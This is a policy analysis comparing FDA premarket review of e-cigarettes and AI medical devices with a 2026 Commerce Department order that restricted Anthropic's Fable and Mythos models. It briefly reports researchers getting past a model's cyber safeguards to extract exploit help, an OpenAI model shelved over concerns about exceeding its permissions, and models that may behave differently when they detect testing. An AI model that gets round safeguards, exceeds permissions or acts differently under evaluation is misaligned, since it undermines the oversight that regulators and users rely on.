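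Each decision also influences companies that have not yet applied. If the FDA approves a heart drug because a two-year trial showed fewer deaths, the next company with a heart drug will plan a similar trial. The FDA can build up a general policy on evidence this way, without writing a regulation, if later applicants have time to respond to earlier decisions. The agency's experience with e-cigarettes and AI medical devices suggests how well this works when products change quickly.

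### Four years of unapproved sales

E-cigarettes reached the American market in 2007. Two years later Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, but that power did not cover e-cigarettes until the FDA adopted a regulation in 2016. By then there were about 7,700 flavours, and around three million school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month, according to figures in the US Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025).

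The 2009 Act requires FDA authorisation for any tobacco product that was not on the market by 15 February 2007, so the 2016 regulation made nearly every e-cigarette in the country illegal to sell. The FDA postponed enforcement for two to three years to give makers time to apply, then tried to extend the deadline to 2022 through guidance. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and a federal court set an earlier deadline, then postponed it to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic.

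A regulator that introduced approval for frontier models would immediately face a similar problem. It could exempt models already in use, temporarily tolerate unlawful sales, or take the models away from people who rely on them. An exemption is simplest, but it can favor more harmful products. Under the 2009 Act, cigarettes already on sale in 2007 did not need premarket approval, while an e-cigarette that might be less harmful did.

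### What the FDA told applicants

To get approval, a maker must show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs how many smokers would quit with the product's help against how many non-smokers would start using it. In Kaplow's terms this is an open standard, and makers wanted to know what evidence would meet it.

Makers of new tobacco products got much advice from the FDA but few firm answers. In October 2018 the FDA told a public meeting that it would require no specific studies. In its 2019 guidance it accepted that little research existed on such new products and did not insist on long-term studies, but it warned that reviews of published research were weaker support. It recommended comparisons with other tobacco products without specifying which one was essential. It also urged makers to submit marketing plans explaining how they would keep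 their products away from children, and it called the information in those plans "critical" in a regulation it proposed that year.

By the deadline, more than 500 companies had applied to sell over 6.5 million products. The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide an application, so it would have had to decide on about 36,000 products a day. Many were presumably slight variations on each other, which would have made the task easier, but the FDA still needed a quick way to sort them. In an internal memorandum of 9 July 2021, it described the lack of a randomised trial, or of a study following the same users over time, as a "fatal flaw". A second memorandum in August allowed for other strong evidence, but the FDA rescinded it eight days later.

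On 26 August 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first refusals of e-cigarette products, covering 55,000 products. The first wave of refusals eventually covered about 1.2 million products from 320 companies. The regulation setting out what an application must contain did not become final until 5 October, a few weeks after these companies had been refused.

In its August announcement, the FDA made it fairly clear that a maker needed a randomised trial, a study of users over time or other sufficiently robust evidence that a flavoured product's benefit to adult smokers outweighed its risk to young people. But the other companies in the queue had all applied almost a year earlier, when they had to guess what the FDA wanted, so the first refusals came too late to improve their applications. Frontier developers are few and release models at different times, so they would be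 less likely to have this problem unless a new law gave them all the same deadline.

### Did the FDA change its mind?

Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, two small companies that made refill liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry", took the FDA to court. Both had submitted a review of published research, and Vapetasia had added a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking. The FDA had found that the survey was not adequately tied to Vapetasia's own products and that neither company had shown that its sweet flavours offered a benefit over tobacco flavour.

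In 2024 a majority of the full Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies. The majority accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana) for describing one set of requirements in its guidance and applying another in its decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in April 2025.

The justices applied the change-in-position doctrine, under which a court first asks whether an agency has changed an existing policy. If so, the agency must show that it knew it was changing the policy, give good reasons and consider whether people had seriously relied on the old one. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better. The companies alleged four changes.

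| Subject | What the FDA had said | What it did | Supreme Court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | No specific study was required | Refused applications without a trial, a long-term user study or equally rigorous evidence | No change |
| Comparisons | Makers could choose suitable products and justify the choice | Required evidence of a benefit over tobacco-flavoured products | No change, because this followed naturally from the guidance |
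| Type of device | Enforcement would focus on flavoured cartridges | Refused flavoured refill liquids too | No change, and good reasons even if there had been one |
| Marketing plans | The plans were "critical" | Did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency" | The FDA no longer disputed the error, and the Fifth Circuit had to reconsider whether it mattered |

The companies lost on the first three points mainly because the FDA had committed itself to so little. It had not required any particular study, so it had not promised to accept a weak one. The justices also noted that the companies had tried to compare sweet flavours with tobacco flavour in their own applications, which suggests that they understood the FDA's concern. After reviewing the research, the companies had even concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether flavours helped people quit.

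The July memorandum looked worse for the FDA, but the Court accepted the agency's statement that it had not used the memorandum in its decisions. The companies would have needed strong evidence of bad faith to overcome that statement, and applicants will rarely have such evidence.

The FDA got into trouble only over marketing plans, where it had been clearest. This gives agencies an unfortunate incentive to be vague, since courts can hold an agency to a plain statement, while hedging every sentence leaves it free to change its approach. The Court described the FDA as "unable or unwilling" to specify what applicants had to provide, yet this vagueness helped the agency win.

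Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to reject that description. She thought the FDA had reasonably allowed some flexibility, and that makers should have expected to need rigorous evidence for products that put young people at risk. Her argument is persuasive for the scientific studies but less so for the marketing plans, which companies had prepared on the FDA's advice.

The FDA argued that ignoring those plans made no difference, because it had since read nearly identical plans from other companies and refused those companies anyway. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this was enough, so Hull, Clissold and colleagues (2025) slightly overstate the decision when they describe it as affirming the refusals in *FDA’s Vape Ban Hits the Right Note*.

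Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, notes that companies often protest that the FDA cannot change its position midstream. After this case, it usually can if it admits the change and explains it. Fair notice arguments give companies little extra help, at least for now. General Electric could ask a court to cancel its fine, but the e-cigarette companies had instead been denied permission to sell their products, which stopped sales just as effectively. The justices declined to decide whether a refusal without clear notice could violate due process. A frontier AI developer whose application failed because of a test nobody had mentioned would have the same difficulty.

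### Can an agency make a rule by refusing everyone?

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have set its standards through rulemaking, the part of the dispute that matters most for the choice between rules and cases. The companies had argued briefly that the agency should have used notice and comment. The Fifth Circuit had also suggested, in a footnote, that the mass refusals amounted to a ban on flavoured e-cigarettes and so violated the 2009 Act's own rulemaking requirements. The justices said they had not agreed to hear this question and that the parties had not argued it fully enough.

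The companies have a reasonable case. The FDA gave hundreds of applicants much the same reason for refusing them, and the companies say it rejected every application for a flavoured product until well after it had refused theirs. An agency that treats a whole category alike, whatever each application contains, seems to be applying a rule.

In the FDA's favor, Chenery generally lets an agency develop its standards as it decides cases. The Act also requires the FDA to refuse any maker that does not prove its case, and a company with a good trial of its product might still have won approval. The FDA probably has the better legal argument, because hundreds of weak applications can fail for the same reason without the agency having made a rule. The marketing plans weaken its position, though, since they could have distinguished one company from another.

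With frontier models, a ban of this kind would be harder to recognise. If a regulator refused three applications in a row because each model could help a hacker, it might have banned a whole class of models, but a court would see three ordinary decisions. Congress could require the regulator to make a rule on what applications must contain before it starts deciding them. The FDA tried to do this for e-cigarettes, but the court-ordered deadline arrived before it had finished the rule.

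### Approving software that will change

A refill liquid stays the same after the FDA approves it, but the maker of an AI program that reads medical scans may want to retrain the program every few months. The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Makers generally have to file another submission for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker with four such improvements a year would have to apply four times, or leave patients with an older version. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* calls this kind of fixed approval insufficient for software that learns from new data.

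By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the number above 1,600 in September. Most of these devices went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This is much less demanding than the trials required for a new drug, so a call for "FDA-style" approval of AI could mean requiring very different amounts of evidence.

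The FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans. The maker describes future changes in its application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

The plan begins with a description of the changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a presentation for manufacturers, advises listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. These could include retraining the software to read the same kind of scan more accurately or enabling it to accept scans from another make of machine. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

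Next, the FDA's guidance asks makers for a test method, called a modification protocol, that explains how they will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. They must keep the test data separate from the training data, because a model can score misleadingly well on examples it has already seen. They also set the pass marks in advance and compare each new version with both the most recent one and the original, because a series of small declines could add up to a large one without any single update looking bad. If a change fails its test and the maker cannot show that the cause lay outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

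The last part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It must also cover effects on the rest of the device, because faster software might, for example, send instructions that the hardware cannot follow.

Another safeguard keeps updates that the FDA has not examined individually from becoming the standard for the next device. A company that wants to show that its new device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan.

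### A faster scan and a new dose

The FDA's example is an imaging system that doctors use with a drug. The software examines the images as they appear and highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the maker speed up the software as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it highlights) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves alone) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software, and the new version processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The maker then documents the change and releases the update without a new submission.

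Now suppose the maker wants to distribute a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The maker has to apply again, because the plan does not mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Even a change inside the plan can pass or fail depending on the sample size and statistical test. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensitivity must be at least 90% and the faster version finds 364 of the 400 cancers in the test data, or 91%. It seems to pass, but with only 400 cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 89%. To be 95% confident that it was above 90%, the maker would need the same 91% result on about 2,200 cancers. If makers could choose the sample size and test after seeing the results, many versions that came close would pass, so the FDA asks for both in advance.

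Makers have already updated devices in this way. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and perform no worse than the original in subgroups of patients.

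### Six years from proposal to guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019 and adopted an action plan in January 2021. Congress expressly authorised them in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (FDA, 2024). In August 2025 it replaced that version with the current one, which covers three routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The process took more than six years, about as long as Pierce estimated for a major regulation, although the guidance is not binding.

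The delay did less damage than it might have, because the FDA could authorise plans for individual devices while it was still writing the guidance. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices it authorised in 2024, about 17%, had a plan. The FDA did not publish its first final guidance until December of that year. It could therefore try the idea on individual devices before settling its general advice, which is the kind of regulatory learning that supporters of case-by-case decisions hope for.

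Still, five out of six devices had no plan. Plans are optional, and some makers may not expect to change their software much. Others may find predicting next year's improvements as hard as submitting a new application. A frontier developer would probably find its improvements even harder to predict.

It is much less clear whether the FDA's system keeps patients safe. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Just three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. The other devices are not necessarily harmful, since a program can read scans accurately even if no one has checked whether its readings lead to better treatment. But with so little evidence about patients, it is too early to say that the change plans have succeeded on safety.

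As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. These devices, the most like frontier models, can invent facts and may behave differently from one setting to another. In March the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which can speed up a review but is not an approval. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for advice on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995 but is still working out how to assess chatbots, even for medical uses.

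### An FDA for frontier models?

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, called for an approval system like the FDA's, in which companies would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it. Hinton said that convincing the FDA about a new drug costs around a billion dollars and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In its draft *AI Threat Prevention Act* of 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, proposed independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems. Members of Congress have also proposed prior approval.

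The burden of proof is the easiest part of product approval to apply to AI, because developers know more about their models than officials do. If the regulator must refuse any application that doesn't let it judge the risk, developers have a strong reason to investigate that risk. The threat of large damages, by contrast, could discourage them from looking. But the e-cigarette cases suggest that this burden is fair only if applicants can find out what they have to prove.

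Regulators could also require evidence about AI in stages, as they do for drugs. Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands, and the FDA can stop a trial before it starts. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar sequence for frontier AI, based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments that would show the model met each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and if the model passed, the developer would get a licence stating how it could deploy the model and what safeguards it had to maintain.

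Because this process starts before release, it could also prevent accidents during testing. The regulator could refuse permission to train until the developer had a properly isolated test environment, which might have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's systems.

The comparison becomes much weaker when the regulator has to decide what the model is for. The FDA judges a medical device for an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Doctors do prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never reviewed, but a trained professional makes that choice for a particular patient. Nobody makes that choice for the millions of people who use a chatbot. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, points out that AI's risks depend heavily on where people use it. It also doubts that AI has a single point of entry to the market, as a drug does, since many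 companies build or adapt systems for their own use.

The imaging system's change plan sets minimum levels of accuracy, so a version that exceeds them is welcome. A frontier model's plan would need upper limits on dangerous abilities, because a model that becomes better at programming may also become better at breaking into computers. The plan could let a developer make the model faster or cheaper to run if its scores on an agreed cyber test stayed below a set level. Giving the model control of a user's computer would require a new application, as the new dose did. The plan would not protect against a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

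Frontier AI also has no agreed trial endpoint, the result that a trial measures to decide whether a product works or does harm. A heart drug can be judged by how many patients survive. For e-cigarettes, the FDA could weigh smokers who quit against young people who start, but it still struggled to explain what would count as proof. *Certified Safe* lists among its five main obstacles both writing a specific and complete set of requirements for releasing a model and designing reliable experiments for each requirement.

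Some possible endpoints are emerging from developers' own tests. IT之家 reported that OpenAI shelved its newest model shortly before Hinton spoke, over concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. A regulator could measure how often a model exceeds its permissions in a fixed set of tasks. But there is no agreed rate at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and one serious breach could matter more than many trivial ones.

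A trial that finds no harm is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a drug. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none has a serious reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such reactions is below about one in 1,000 for similar patients. A developer could run a model through 3,000 tasks in an afternoon, but criminals will search for a request that works, rather than choosing requests at random, and then share it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

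For these reasons, a regulator could certify that a model poses little risk of particular harms much more credibly than it could certify the model as safe overall. It might require evidence that the model gives criminals little help with cyberattacks and that its safeguards withstand a month of expert attempts to defeat them. This approval would be narrower than many supporters of an FDA for AI want, but developers would know what they had to prove.

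Delay and cost would still be problems. A 180-day review, the limit for an e-cigarette application, would take up half the life of a model that its developer replaced after a year. A billion-dollar approval would roughly double the cost of a model if *Certified Safe* is right that training one could cost a billion dollars by 2027. Google could pay that, but a smaller competitor might have to give up.

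The regulator's funding could also weaken it. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and it worries that this gives companies influence over the agency. The FDA collects those fees from many companies, but an AI regulator funded the same way might depend on three developers for most of its budget, so rejecting one developer's product could cost it a large part of its income.

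## What happened when the US government restricted frontier models by individual order?

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was much more abrupt than an FDA review. The letter restricted two models that Anthropic had already released, and by that night nobody outside the company could use them.

### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had suggested a different approach, with a voluntary framework and a disclaimer of mandatory licensing. But in the Federal Register text, the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and Commerce already had broad powers over exports.

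On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

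Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. They got Fable to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the US and those on its own staff. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Wilfully breaching export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company has good reason to cut off too many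 people rather than too few.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

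Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter did not ease the controls on Fable. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again on 1 July.

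By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and when it does, Fable's users get an answer from an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

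This outcome resembles a consent order. The company changed its product and accepted duties covering future models, and no court tested the government's theory. But a consent order is usually public. Here Anthropic chose to describe its promises, and it did not explain whether Commerce had made any of them a condition of lifting the controls. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but another company could not learn from that what to fix.

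### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls are public. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security lists the items and destinations that need a licence. The bureau can also impose a licence requirement privately by sending a company an is-informed letter, which competitors may never hear about. It does this when it decides that a particular kind of transaction carries too much risk. The company needs a licence for those transactions from the moment it receives the letter. It can then stop them, apply for a licence or try to change the bureau's mind.

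Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and they often come before a broader public restriction. In August 2022, Commerce wrote to Nvidia about its most advanced chips, and about six weeks later it published general limits. A letter used this way restricts sales while officials finish a rule. Commerce did not follow the Anthropic letter with a general rule on AI models.

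A letter also needs less agreement inside the government. Commerce can issue an is-informed letter without approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, although those departments review applications for export licences, including any made under such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

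Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the letter looks more like a rule for a single company than a judgment on its conduct, because it governed what Anthropic could do next and did not accuse it of any breach. That classification would normally decide which procedures Commerce had to follow, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's work under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and court review.

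### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to see the two provisions Commerce had cited.

The narrower one is a regulation on military intelligence that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce never explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

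The other provision, in the 2018 Act, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It helps Commerce by expressly permitting interim controls, including informing a person that it needs a licence. However, the same section calls for officials to identify those technologies through an interagency process with a notice and comment period, and Kessler's testimony is awkward for Commerce on this point. Commerce could reply that it had already gone through this process in 2018, when it asked for comments on a list of emerging technologies that included AI. But that list described AI in very general terms, long before anyone had built a model like Mythos.

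Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous answers it can produce, and any access to the running model.

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But customers use Fable over the internet while its weights stay on servers, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees may include people needed to fix the problem.

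Access to a model is harder to fit into the law. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export to that person's home country only if the company has "released" the technology. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had also treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce clearly had that power already.

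Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access can therefore transfer some of what makes a model valuable, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the US as an export. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

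The theory about answers is more promising for the government. "Technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for making a hacking tool. This theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. The legal argument for the ban therefore depends on how well Fable's safeguards worked, which is disputed. In the letter, Commerce restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

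Commerce's legal argument was therefore weakest against ordinary customers using a hosted model, where the order did the most damage. The bureau has since changed its view on renting out advanced chips, but it did so in the public rule it issued in November.

### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, which it described as integral to its platform. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that Fable and its answers might count as "informational materials", which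 a separate sanctions law protects.

The exemption from court review would have made this difficult. Coinbase won a partial victory against the SEC because the agency had not properly explained its refusal. A company restricted under the 2018 Act can't make that argument under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts can still hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or goes plainly beyond the statute, but the second kind rarely succeeds. In NRC v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". Legion might have lost even with good arguments, because it would have had to show that remote access was clearly not an export.

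No judge decided the question, because Legion dropped its case after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, maintained that the case had always been about more than Legion (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it could recur and would again end too soon for a ruling, but a customer that has its product back has little reason to pay to keep the case going. Commerce benefits because it has not lost in court and can send another letter on the same legal theory.

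### The case for the order

Anthropic released Fable on a Tuesday, and Commerce had restricted it by Friday evening. A process that begins with a published proposal could not have moved that fast. If the government was right about the danger, every extra day would have given hostile hackers more time to find what Amazon had found. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that the White House was worried about China's access to the model.

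David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the order as a last resort. In Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein recounts, a trusted partner showed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler denied that Commerce had simply acted on Amazon's complaint, telling the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

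The government also got a remedy in 18 days, whereas the FTC's first attempt at a rule on cancelling subscriptions took five years and failed. The letter was far faster than any other tool available to an agency. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern but may also have been misguided or disproportionate.

It is less clear how much danger the remedy removed. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and every one it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reported that government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but others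 can easily repeat the tests, and the government has published nothing that contradicts them. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this particular bypass.

Secrecy is also harder to defend than speed. Officials had a good reason not to publish an unfixed bypass, but they could have kept the technique secret and still explained their legal authority and the kind of ability that worried them. Bloomberg published the letter two weeks before Fable's return, which showed other developers which law Commerce was relying on. Publication presumably gave attackers nothing useful, since the letter contained no technical details, according to Anthropic.

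### The case against it

The Cato Institute judged the order by several rule-of-law principles: people should be able to know the rules and adjust to them in advance, and officials should have clear authority for what they do and treat like cases alike. Cato thought hardly anyone in the industry had expected export controls on a model. It also thought Commerce should be writing to other companies with similar models if it believed its own reasoning.

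If Sacks is right, the complaint about lack of warning is only partly justified, because Anthropic knew before the letter arrived that officials wanted Fable fixed or withdrawn. That private notice did not cover the legal power Commerce would use. The courts' fair notice doctrine would not have helped Anthropic much either way, because Commerce was restricting the company's future conduct and sought no penalty for the past.

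The complaint about equal treatment is stronger. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The reason may be innocent, since officials had a report about Fable and perhaps none about its competitors. But Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026).

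That ruling concerned a different department and decision, so it is not proof that Commerce acted from spite, but it shows why published reasons matter. Just Security suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation by describing the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. Without that explanation, neither outsiders nor courts can distinguish a security decision from a grudge.

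Critics also called the order too severe. The R Street Institute observed that every AI model, like all software, has flaws that need fixing, and asked whether any newly reported flaw could now get a model shut down. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objected that Fable had gone offline within a day of a company's complaint even though the government had reviewed it before launch. CEPA overstates that review by calling the model "cleared", since no law provided for clearance, but officials did have a chance to raise concerns earlier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the administration had bypassed its own voluntary framework and used the fastest and least accountable power it had.

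Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies. For example, Commerce could have given Anthropic a few days to send the affected requests to an older model, as it eventually did, and restricted Fable only if the company didn't do so. That would have left nearly all of Fable's users unaffected. It is unclear whether officials could lawfully have ordered this, because export law mainly governs permission to send an item and gives them little power to change its design.

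### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. The company had already shown officials what the model could do and named the partners who would get it first. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

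The *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit the model to government-vetted partners. OpenAI's own wording is weaker. It describes sharing a list of partners with officials, which is different from letting them choose who is on it.

No published order compelled OpenAI to do any of this, but Kessler later linked the voluntary programme to the bureau's export powers. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler said developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary route. Kessler testified about three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so this cannot prove why OpenAI agreed, but it is good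 evidence of how the official in charge wants developers to understand the Anthropic letter.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". The description fits Mythos almost exactly, because for four days Anthropic could supply it only to customers on a government list. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI could legally have refused. A developer that believes Kessler would still act much as if it needed a licence, but it would have no application deadline, no written criteria and no refusal that it could challenge.

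### The framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in the summer. It was supposed to set out how they would protect a model while they had access to it and who would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

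Some of the framework's content has leaked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. They asked the White House to let developers keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and it agreed. The framework therefore had a kind of comment process, open to three companies. It reportedly applies to proprietary models, which would leave out models that anyone can download.

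The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses that a voluntary scheme might have even if it were public. Major developers could decline to join, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. Fable illustrates the last problem, since weeks of testing before its release did not find the method that Amazon reported within days.

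Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, and more than two dozen groups from the left and right later asked for the framework in a letter that Semafor reported.

On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials withheld them despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

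The government did have to describe the records it was withholding. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from May, which officials identified as the record bearing on the programme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access to a model. Officials were therefore still making decisions about individual models and partners more than six weeks after finishing the framework.

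One of the government's reasons for withholding the framework is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. In August a White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but saw no need to publicize it. In October the government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security information, which applies only to material that officials have properly classified. The executive order does not describe the framework as classified, but officials may have classified it after the August remark, or the remark may have been wrong.

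### What could other developers learn from the order?

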